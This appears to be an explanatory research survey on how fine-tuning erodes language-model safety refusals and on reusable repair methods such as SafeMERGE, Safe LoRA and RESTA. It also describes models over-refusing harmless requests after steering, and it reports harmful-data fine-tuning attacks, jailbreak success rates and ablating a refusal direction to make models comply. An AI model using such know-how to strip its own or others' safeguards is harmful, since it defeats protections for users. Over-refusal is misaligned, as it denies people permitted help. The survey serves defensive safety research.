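# Reusing One Safety Model Across Many Fine-Tuning Tasks

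## How fine-tuning weakens safety, and what a safety reference model is

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at one job. Companies and researchers use it to turn a general assistant into a mathematics tutor or a tool for medical questions. A known side effect is that the model often becomes more willing to answer requests it used to refuse, such as a request for working malware, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. One proposed repair is to train a single extra model for safety, called the safety reference model, and then merge parts of it into each fine-tuned model.

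*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) measured how fine-tuning affected the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an assistant with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. Fine-tuning it on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, raised its accuracy on such problems from 22.7% to 27.4%. It also raised the share of unsafe answers to the 400 harmful requests in the DirectHarm test set from 5.0% to 27.8%, or from 20 answers to about 111. The damage does not simply track how much the model learns. Fine-tuning the same model on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, raised accuracy much more, from 55.2% to 72.6%, but raised the share of unsafe answers only to 12.5%.

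### From base model to task model

A developer first trains a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but it only continues text and hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer then trains it on example conversations, and often on human judgements of better and worse answers, to produce a chat model that follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. Fine-tuning the chat model on a downstream task produces a task model. To teach a model to refuse, developers use safety data, which pairs harmful prompts with safe responses, usually refusals.

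In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) did the instruction training, safety training and fine-tuning themselves, starting from the Llama-2 base model. After instruction training alone, 63.3% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were harmful. Adding about 7,700 safety examples reduced this to 3.3%. Fine-tuning on harmless data then reversed about half of that reduction. The rate rose to 32.3% with Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and to 29.7% with SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

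Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had brought the effect to wide notice two years earlier in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. After one pass over Alpaca, a harmless dataset, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the effect worse. Fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised the shares to 80.0% and 91.8%. Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore weakens safety less than an attack does, but the people doing it don't know they are taking a risk. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than those of 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over.

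Many of these experiments leave the chat model's own weights alone and train a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation). Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes it and learns two thin matrices, $A$ of size $d \times r$ and $B$ of size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. Their product is the update:

$$\Delta W = AB, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W + \gamma AB,$$

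with $\gamma$ a fixed scaling factor. The adapter has $r(d+k)$ trainable numbers where full fine-tuning has $dk$. In Llama-2-7B the matrices that Djuhera and colleagues adapt are 4,096 by 4,096, and they use rank 8. That makes 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers for one matrix instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. (They put the trainable share of the whole model at about 1%, which looks too high: two such matrices in each of 32 layers come to 4.2 million numbers, under 0.1% of the total.) The practical point is that everything the model learned from the task sits in a small, separate object. A second adapter, trained from the same chat model on safety data, has the same shape and attaches to the same frozen weights, so one can average the two.

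### Why harmless data weaken safety

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides explanations of why fine-tuning weakens safety into model-centric and data-centric ones. The model-centric explanation is that safety training is shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat begins 96.1% of its answers to harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the same prompts harmfully. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. Most of the difference between the safe model and the unsafe one is therefore in the choice of the first few words. If fine-tuning changes that choice, nothing later in the answer stops the model from responding harmfully.

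The same team tested the idea by fine-tuning on SAMSum again, with a penalty that keeps the model's first five tokens close to what the chat model would have produced. The rate of harmful answers was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without the penalty, and the quality of the summaries barely changed. This is better evidence than the observation about stock phrases because the experiment directly changes the supposed cause. It does not explain why models differ so much. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT went through the same training without the penalty, and its rate of harmful answers rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

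The data-centric account focuses on the training examples. Each example pushes the model's weights in some direction (its gradient), and some harmless examples may push them the same way as harmful ones. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) ranked the harmless examples in Alpaca by how closely their gradients matched those of ten harmful answers and how little they matched those of safe answers to the same prompts. After fine-tuning on the top 100, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 66.5% of test prompts, compared with 13.0% after fine-tuning on a random 100 and 3.8% after fine-tuning on the bottom 100. Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or arithmetic. Rewriting the answers of a random 100 as lists, without changing their subject, raised the rate of harmful answers from 13.0% to 55.5%.

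He and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture, and there are reasons to treat it as one. The similarity between GSM8K's push and the harmful push was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, or almost none. When they ranked Alpaca examples only by closeness to harmful data, the bottom 100 did slightly more damage than the top 100. The ranking matched the damage only when they added a comparison with safe answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the examples that conflict most with safety, those that conflict least and a random selection all broke safety to a similar degree. This evidence suggests that conflicting pushes can cause the damage, but that it can also happen without them.

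In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain theoretically how low-conflict data could weaken safety. They assume that safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions among the weights, and that training on a harmless task at first moves the weights at right angles to them. They prove that training can still curve into those directions, with a loss of safety that early on grows as the fourth power of training time. The proof requires the task and the sensitive directions to be coupled in a particular way, and how often real tasks meet that condition is an empirical question. Guo and colleagues find that the refusal signal survives inside the fine-tuned model, but the last layers no longer act on it. If that is right, a repair has to reconnect the existing signal, which is a smaller job than teaching safety again.

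### Before, during or after

Developers can protect a model's safety at three points. Before fine-tuning, they can try to build a chat model whose safety is harder to weaken. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that models trained on safety material during pretraining keep their safety substantially better through later fine-tuning than models trained on it only afterwards. This option is available mainly to whoever trains the original model.

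The usual remedy during fine-tuning is to mix safety data into the task data. This helps, but often not enough. When Qi and colleagues (2023) added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time, compared with 31.8% without the safety examples and 5.5% before fine-tuning. Doubling the number of safety examples brought no further improvement. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose an old skill while learning a new one. The paper's best method stores safety examples with the safe model's original outputs and penalises the model for drifting from those outputs. All such methods require control over every training run.

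Repair after fine-tuning changes the weights of the finished task model, whoever made it. This kind of repair can use a safety reference model, which is a copy of the chat model fine-tuned only on safety data. Djuhera and colleagues make theirs with at most 2,500 harmful prompts and safe answers from a public collection. They then blend it into the layers of the task model that seem to have drifted from safety.

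Djuhera and colleagues claim that the reference is task-agnostic. Building it requires no data from the downstream task, so a developer can train it once and use it for different fine-tuning tasks. An organisation with twenty task models built on one chat model would train one reference instead of twenty. Djuhera and colleagues trained a separate reference for each of the four chat models they worked with, and they do not propose that a reference made from Llama-2 could repair a model made from Alibaba's Qwen-2.

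"Task-agnostic" describes how the reference was built. That makes reuse possible, but only experiments can show whether the repair works on a new task. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) makes a more cautious claim about reuse. It also builds one safety component for reuse across tasks within a family of compatible models, but it uses a few examples to readjust the component's strength layer by layer for each task model.

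### Measuring harm

All these percentages come from the same kind of test. The experimenter gives the model a fixed list of harmful prompts, and a second model, the judge, decides whether each answer is unsafe. The harmfulness score is the share of answers that the judge flags, so lower is safer. Many papers call the same quantity the attack success rate (ASR), even when the test involves no attack.

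The two most important lists here are HEx-PHI and DirectHarm4 (DirectHarm for short). HEx-PHI, from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, has 330 prompts, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid. DirectHarm, from *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), has 100 prompts each on malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. Lyu and colleagues chose these categories because fine-tuned models fail on them more often than on others, so DirectHarm scores are high by design and are a poor estimate of how a model behaves across all kinds of harmful request.

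The studies also use different judges. Djuhera and colleagues use Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, and check it against Google's ShieldGemma-9B. The two agree closely, with Llama-Guard flagging 27.8% and ShieldGemma 27.3% on the GSM8K case. Lyu and colleagues have GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and count only the 5s as harmful, which is a stricter standard. The table collects five results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K. AdvBench, in the first row, is an older list of 520 harmful instructions.

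| Study | Harmful prompts | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 100 GSM8K examples | AdvBench | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | HEx-PHI | Llama-Guard-3 | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| Lyu and colleagues, plain chat format | DirectHarm | GPT-4 | 2.8% | 11.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues, Alpaca text format | DirectHarm | GPT-4 | 16.3% | 57.5% |

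Every study finds a rise, but its size depends heavily on the set-up. The last two rows differ only in the prompt template, the fixed wording wrapped around each question in training and testing. Comparisons within one study are therefore far more reliable than comparisons between studies. Small gaps mean little even within a study, because with 400 prompts, chance alone moves a score near 10% by about 1.5 percentage points.

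These tests are also limited because their prompts ask for harm openly. Djuhera and colleagues exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request or trick the model into answering. A model that refuses open requests may still answer disguised ones. *NeST* (2026) reports an average jailbreak ASR of 44.5% across ten models before fine-tuning and 53.8% after it. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that begin in the style of GSM8K problems and turn into harmful requests. After GSM8K training, these prompts often succeeded, even when the training data included safety examples.

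Each test prompt also stands alone, so the scores don't measure safety in long conversations, where a user can work towards a harmful answer step by step. They don't measure over-refusal either. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score a perfect 0%. That extreme case would show up in task accuracy, but a model that solves its mathematics problems and refuses to explain which household cleaners are dangerous to mix would not.

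Reusing one safety model raises three questions. The first is why a correction made without knowledge of the task should work for damage from fine-tuning on both mathematics and medicine. The second is how many safety examples the reference model needs before adding more stops helping. The third is whether a general collection of refusals covers the harms specific to a field such as telecoms or medicine, or whether safety data from that field would work better. Djuhera and colleagues leave the third question to future work.

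## How the reference model is built once and merged into each task model

SafeMERGE, a procedure by Djuhera and colleagues, uses four sets of weights. Two, the base model and the chat model, are public downloads. The other two are LoRA adapters trained from the chat model, one on the downstream task and one on safety data. For each matrix that the adapters change, SafeMERGE checks whether the task update points in roughly the same directions as the changes that turned the base model into the chat model. Where it doesn't, SafeMERGE blends in some of the safety adapter.

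### Training the reference

The safety data are public and come from Bianchi and colleagues, who released them with their work on safety tuning. Djuhera and colleagues train the reference for ten epochs (full passes through the data) in batches of 32. The adapter covers two matrices in each layer, the query and value projections of the attention mechanism, which controls what information each token receives from earlier tokens. In total, it covers 64 matrices in the Llama models and 56 in the Qwen models.

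For each chat model, the researchers trained four reference models, on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples, and kept the safest. They measured safety on DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, which they also used later to score the merged models, so the choice of reference model is slightly tuned to the test.

An adapter is a sensible form for a safety component that will be merged into other models. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that updates from safety training with LoRA barely overlap with the main directions of the model's weights, while updates from full fine-tuning overlap much more.

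### Finding the matrices that have drifted

The test for drift comes from an earlier repair method, *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Its starting assumption is that the difference between the chat model and the base model shows where safety training changed the weights. For one weight matrix,

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F},$$

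where the aligned model is the chat model, the unaligned model is the base model, and $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. Multiplying the task update $\Delta W_f$ by $C$ keeps the parts of it that lie along the main directions of $V$ and weakens or removes the rest. SafeMERGE then measures how much this multiplication turned the update:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f\rangle}{\lVert \Delta W_f\rVert_F\,\lVert C\,\Delta W_f\rVert_F}.$$

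The angle brackets mean "multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the results", so $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the update and its projected version. An update that lies along a single direction of $V$ keeps its direction and has $\rho = 1$. The more of the update lies outside the safety subspace, the lower $\rho$ falls. With a threshold $\tau$ and a weight $\alpha$, both between 0 and 1, the rule is

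$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = \begin{cases}\alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s & \text{if } \rho < \tau,\\ \Delta W_f & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\Delta W_s$ is the matching update from the reference.

### A worked example

Take a model with a single two-by-two matrix, and let

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W_f=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W_s=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \tau=0.7,\quad \alpha=0.8.$$

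Safety training changed only the top-left entry. The task update has length 5, with a component of 3 along that direction and 4 at right angles to it. Since $\lVert V\rVert_F = 2$,

$$C=\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C\,\Delta W_f=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho=\frac{3\times 6}{5\times 6}=0.60.$$

That is below 0.7, so SafeMERGE merges the matrix:

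$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = 0.8\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}+0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.6&0\\3.2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Running the test again on the merged matrix gives $2.6/\sqrt{2.6^2+3.2^2} = 0.63$, so it would still fail. The method uses $\rho$ only to select which matrices to merge and does not aim for a particular value afterward, so this is not a mistake, but it shows that the intervention is mild. Most of the change comes from shrinking the task update by a fifth, which reduces the component at right angles to $V$ from 4 to 3.2 and the component along $V$ from 3 to 2.4. The reference then adds back 0.2 along $V$. Merging with the unmodified chat model would do only the shrinking, so a comparison with that simpler merge is needed to show how much the reference contributes.

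The test also ignores the sign of the task update. In the example, reversing the sign leaves $\rho$ at 0.60, because the projection changes sign too. An update with −2 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere would cancel the safety training completely, yet it has $\rho = 1$, so SafeMERGE would not merge that layer. Djuhera and colleagues describe the merged layers as those whose updates are orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction, but the formula can detect only the orthogonal ones. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the updates lay far from their projections, so the test does respond to at least one kind of deliberate damage.

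$V$ may also contain more than safety, since the same training teaches a base model to follow instructions. Hsu and colleagues tested this by replacing the base model with a copy of the chat model fine-tuned on a few harmful examples. That copy can still follow instructions, so its difference from the chat model should mostly reflect safety. The repaired models scored almost the same whether $V$ was built with the base model or the copy. Djuhera and colleagues likewise built the subspace for Qwen-2 with a safety-tuned model and found that most of the projections stayed the same.

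### Settings and design choices

The best thresholds $\tau$ fell between 0.6 and 0.8, with 0.65 for Qwen-2, 0.7 for Llama-2 and 0.75 for Llama-3.1. The best values of $\alpha$ fell between 0.6 and 0.9, so the reference supplies 10% to 40% of each merged update. Raising $\tau$ merges more matrices, which improves safety but somewhat reduces task accuracy. At $\tau = 1$, SafeMERGE becomes an ordinary merge of the two whole adapters.

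Djuhera and colleagues present the method as selective, though at the chosen thresholds it merges 28 of 64 matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56, more than half, in the Qwen models. But merging as few as eight matrices substantially reduced harmfulness in every model.

The main ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a method to see what it contributes) replaces the cosine with Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance depends on an update's size as well as its direction, so it can flag a large but harmless update. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

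| Model | Version | GSM8K accuracy | DirectHarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat model | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| | Task model | 78.2% | 28.3% |
| | Merged, Euclidean distance | 42.1% | 17.4% |
| | Merged, cosine | 78.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Chat model | 58.4% | 18.2% |
| | Task model | 70.1% | 25.3% |
| | Merged, Euclidean distance | 45.3% | 15.8% |
| | Merged, cosine | 72.9% | 8.2% |

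Cosine is clearly better, but the size of the gap is suspicious. Flagging the wrong matrices should make the model lose some of what it learned from the task, but it is harder to see why it would push Llama-3.1 more than 30 points below the chat model, which never had the task training. Something else probably went wrong in the Euclidean version, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the cosine test than it looks. Merging the same number of randomly chosen matrices would be a more direct check.

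Djuhera and colleagues also tried two more elaborate ways of merging, but the plain weighted average was the most reliable of the three. DARE sets a random share of an update's entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. It performed about as well as the plain average. TIES drops small changes and keeps only the entries where the two updates have the same sign. It made Llama-2 safer on GSM8K, but on PubMedQA it returned accuracy to 55.2%, the chat model's score before fine-tuning.

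They chose $\tau$ and $\alpha$ using scores on the test prompts, as earlier papers did, because DirectHarm and HEx-PHI have no separate validation set. To check for overfitting, they repeated the search for Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, using 20% of the data to pick the threshold and the other 80% to test it. The search again gave a threshold of about 0.7, and the scores on the held-out data were consistent with the main results, which is some evidence against overfitting, though only for this model and task.

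### What carries over to the next task

A developer who has repaired one task model can reuse the reference adapter and the matrices $V$ and $C$, since none of them depends on the task. The settings are also worth keeping as defaults. For three telecoms datasets, Djuhera and colleagues kept the thresholds from their earlier tasks and used $\alpha = 0.7$ for every model.

The values of $\rho$ and the list of matrices to merge depend on the task update, so both have to be computed again for each task. This takes little compute. Djuhera and colleagues describe the work as proportional to the number of weights in the adapter, which leaves out the multiplication by $C$. With that included, the total for Llama-2 is about 8.6 billion multiplications across all 64 matrices, a little more than the model needs to process a single token.

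Safety testing also has to be repeated for each new task. The reference model's good safety score was measured with all 64 of its updates at full strength. A merged Llama-2 model contains 28 of them at a fifth of their strength, mixed with updates that were not part of the reference model's training. The algebra does not guarantee that this fraction is enough for a new task. Testing on both lists requires generating and judging 730 answers, and a developer who wants to compare several thresholds has to repeat this for each one.

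### What reuse saves

One simple way to compare building a reference model with mixing safety examples into each task's training data is to count how many times a model trains on a safety example. Training a reference on 1,000 examples for 10 epochs takes 10,000 such passes. If a developer tries all four dataset sizes before choosing, the total is 4,100 × 10 = 41,000. Either way, the developer does this training once for all tasks. Mixing 2,500 examples into GSM8K, which Djuhera and colleagues train on for six epochs, takes 15,000 passes. For PubMedQA, with two epochs, it takes 5,000.

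| Task models to protect | Reference, size known in advance | Reference, four sizes tried | 2,500 examples mixed into each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10,000 | 41,000 | 15,000 |
| GSM8K and PubMedQA | 10,000 | 41,000 | 20,000 |
| Ten tasks like each of these | 10,000 | 41,000 | 200,000 |

If the size is known in advance, the reference model takes less compute from the first task like GSM8K. Counting all four trials, it takes less compute overall from the third task like GSM8K or the ninth like PubMedQA. This comparison slightly favors mixing in data, because it leaves out the trials needed to find the right amount, each of which repeats the whole task training.

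Reusing the reference model still saves little training compared with what the task itself requires. The 2,500 safety examples are 28% of the GSM8K training data but only 1.2% of PubMedQA's, so the saving almost disappears for a large dataset. Most developers will probably care more that the reference model can be merged into task models that have already finished training.

### Repairs that need no safety data

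SafeMERGE is one of several methods that build a safety component once and apply it to many models. They differ mainly in what needs training and how often.

Safe LoRA itself trains nothing. It uses the same test as SafeMERGE, but where $\rho$ falls below the threshold it replaces the task update with its projection:

$$\Delta W_f \;\rightarrow\; C\,\Delta W_f \quad \text{if } \rho<\tau.$$

In the worked example, this would turn the update into a matrix with 6 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The component of 4 at right angles to $V$ would disappear, along with whatever the model had learned there, whereas SafeMERGE keeps 3.2 of the 4. Because $C$ grows with the size of $V$, the component along $V$ would double from 3 to 6, which a true projection would not do. SafeMERGE avoids this problem because it uses $C$ only to compute a cosine, which ignores length.

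Hsu and colleagues derive $C$ as a faster substitute for the standard projection matrix $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, which took about 250 times as long to compute. If $V$ is square and has full rank, the standard formula gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Yet in their test on the model trained on harmful examples, the standard matrix lowered the average harmfulness rating from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, while $C$ lowered it to 1.055. The standard matrix did have an effect, so $V$ must have had less than full rank or the computed inverse must have been inexact. $C$ is useful because, unlike the standard matrix, it gives more weight to the directions in which safety training changed the model most.

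MergeAlign also relies on existing models, but it is meant for experts in a field such as medicine or finance that may never have had safety training. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, subtract the base model from the expert to get a domain vector, and interpolate between that and an alignment vector. The preprint, *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024), takes the alignment vector from the general-purpose chat model built on the same base. In its simplest form, with a weight $t$ between 0 and 1,

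$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-t)\,(\theta_{\text{expert}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) + t\,(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

For each weight matrix, the last bracket is $V$, so MergeAlign adds to the model the same difference that SafeMERGE uses only for measurement. If the expert was fine-tuned from the chat model, so that $\theta_{\text{expert}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta W_f$, the merged model is $\theta_{\text{chat}} + (1-t)\,\Delta W_f$, and the merge only shrinks the task update. For the merge to supply safety training that the expert lacked, the expert must have been trained from the base model separately from the chat model.

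### Repairs that train a safety component once

RESTA gets its safety component from a deliberately harmful model. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tune the chat model on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers. They subtract the result from the chat model and add half of the difference to each task model:

$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{task}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

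They prefer the harmful copy to the base model because it remains helpful, so the difference should contain safety and little else. The reasoning behind the repair is that fine-tuning adds a useful change $\delta_{\text{task}}$ and also removes some amount $\lambda$ of the safety vector. After the repair,

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - (\lambda-\gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}},$$

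and the damage cancels exactly if $\gamma = \lambda$. But $\lambda$ is unknown and presumably differs from task to task, while $\gamma$ stays at 0.5. A model that lost little safety gets the same correction, in every layer, as one that lost a great deal. Their tests on a model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions suggest there is some room for error, since task performance stayed close to its original level until $\gamma$ reached about 1.

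Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same vector for five tasks, with one version for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning. Building the vector drew on one of those tasks, however. To find the 100 questions, they fine-tuned the model on the English Alpaca data, which was one of the five tasks, and picked questions that the fine-tuned model answered unsafely. Those questions came from one of their four test lists, so the other three lists are a fairer test.

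The choice of harmful data matters too. Djuhera and colleagues could not obtain the original dataset, so they trained harmful copies of Llama-2 on two public ones. The copy trained on AdvBench answered 38.3% of DirectHarm prompts harmfully, and the copy trained on HarmfulQA answered 94.0%. Models this different will give quite different safety vectors. Unlike SafeMERGE, RESTA also requires someone to create and store a model that answers harmful requests.

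The method that most resembles SafeMERGE in its use of a reference is NLSR. Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR*, start with two adapters of different safety. The weaker, $W_0$, comes from ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. The stronger, $W_a$, comes from preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They then continue past the stronger one in the same direction:

$$W_e = (1+\beta)\,W_a - \beta\,W_0 = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

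The result $W_e$ is the reference, an exaggerated version of the safer model that needs no further training. NLSR uses a set of safety examples to find the 20% of adapter entries that matter most for safe answers. For each task model, it compares those entries with the reference, layer by layer. The layers with the lowest similarity are the most likely to have these entries overwritten with the reference's values, and all other entries keep their values from fine-tuning. SafeMERGE instead blends the whole matrix at low strength.

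Their experiments suggest that how well such a repair works depends on how the model was first trained to be safe. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with 5% harmful examples in the data. When the model's safety came from preference training with DPO, a common method, the repair reduced the harmfulness score from 56.6% to 20.4%. When it came only from ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers, the score fell from 53.3% to 46.6%. SafeMERGE's reference also comes from ordinary fine-tuning, but it starts from a chat model that has had much more extensive safety training, so the weak result may not apply to it.

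### Methods that train something for every task

Some methods reuse a safe model but still have to learn something new for each task. SOMF, an earlier method from the same team, is one of them. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, learn a mask $M$ that decides, entry by entry, which parts of the task update to keep:

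$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\, M \odot (\theta_{\text{task}} - \theta_{\text{safe}}).$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. A weight returns to its value in the original safe model where the mask is 0 and keeps the task's change where the mask is 1. DPO trains the mask on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, using a smooth approximation because a strict choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient. The mask allows much finer control than a threshold on $\rho$, but its training uses the particular task models being repaired. One mask can serve several task models if a developer merges them into a single model, but a task that arrives later needs new training.

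TOSS uses reference models in a different way, to clean the training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, train one reference on harmful answers ($\theta^h$) and another on good examples of the task ($\theta^u$). They give every token $y$ in the training answers a score,

$$S(y) = \log P(y;\theta^h) - \log P(y;\theta^u),$$

where each probability takes into account the question and the earlier part of the answer. A high score means that the harmful model finds the token much more likely than the task model does. They exclude the highest-scoring 10% of tokens from the training loss and then fine-tune as usual. The harmful reference can serve many tasks, but the task reference cannot, and the method requires control over the training run. In return, it stops some of the damage before it happens.

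When Li and colleagues used only the harmful reference instead of both, safety improved but task performance fell considerably, because the method also discarded tokens that the task needed. SafeMERGE has no second reference, so it relies on making partial changes to only some of the matrices to protect the task.

TOSS allows another kind of reuse, from one model to another. Li and colleagues selected tokens with Llama-3-8B and used that selection to train two smaller Llama models that split text into tokens the same way. The training data included about 22,000 harmful examples. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8B model's answers on HEx-PHI beat those of an ordinarily fine-tuned version 87.5% of the time. With the reused selection, the figures were 66.9% for the 3B model and 69.9% for the 1B model, where 50% would mean no improvement.

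## Theory: why one safety update might work for many tasks

The argument for reusing one safety reference model has three premises. First, refusal depends on a small part of the model, so a small update can restore it. Second, developers can add together updates they trained separately. Third, the safety update interacts so little with task updates that the same one works for all of them. The evidence is fairly good for the first premise, mixed for the second, and weakest for the third, which matters most for reuse.

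### Refusal as a small target

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position, from which they chose the most effective. With $\hat r$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, they removed it from every activation $x$:

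$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x.$$

Thirteen open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, then answered harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding the direction at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues identified the refusal direction in the model's activations, but they also removed it permanently by editing the weights. The edit to each matrix had rank one, so a rank-8 adapter could in principle hold a change that small. However, this shows only that a small edit can destroy refusal, and rebuilding it could take a larger change.

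In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored safety in damaged task models by training them on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B had left attack success rates of 7.6% for GSM8K, 18.5% for database queries and 30.9% for SAMSum. The safety training reduced all three to zero without changing task scores. The same example worked for every task, as reuse requires. But the researchers trained each task model separately, so the update could adapt to that model's particular damage, which a reference made in advance cannot do.

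Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, which also suggests that a safety update only has to correct a small part of the answer. If all task models fail at the same few words, they need similar corrections. How far into the answer safety training reaches may depend on the training method, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training material and raised a measure of how strongly models suppress unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 of the answer from 3.3 to 9.0. A reference that mainly teaches opening refusals might restore less of the safety of a model trained this way.

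Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose a broader explanation. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge, so safety training only needs to teach it to choose between complying and refusing, and to give it a few stock refusals. If so, that choice should be much the same whether the model later learns algebra or biology.

To test whether a few components control this choice, they removed the 1.3% of units in Llama-2-7B-Chat that mattered most for safety and least for other abilities. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the attack success rate rose from 18% to 84%, while average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. Removing 1.4% of the units in Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate from 29% to 93%, though accuracy fell further, from 61.2% to 57.6%.

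*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different internal directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusals based on a model's lack of ability. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. This supports the idea of a shared control, but it also means a general safety update could make a task model refuse harmless questions.

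### Adding updates trained separately

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) popularised the idea that weight changes can be added. Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights gives a task vector. Adding several task vectors to the original model often produces one model that performs well on all the tasks, and subtracting a vector can remove a behaviour such as writing toxic text.

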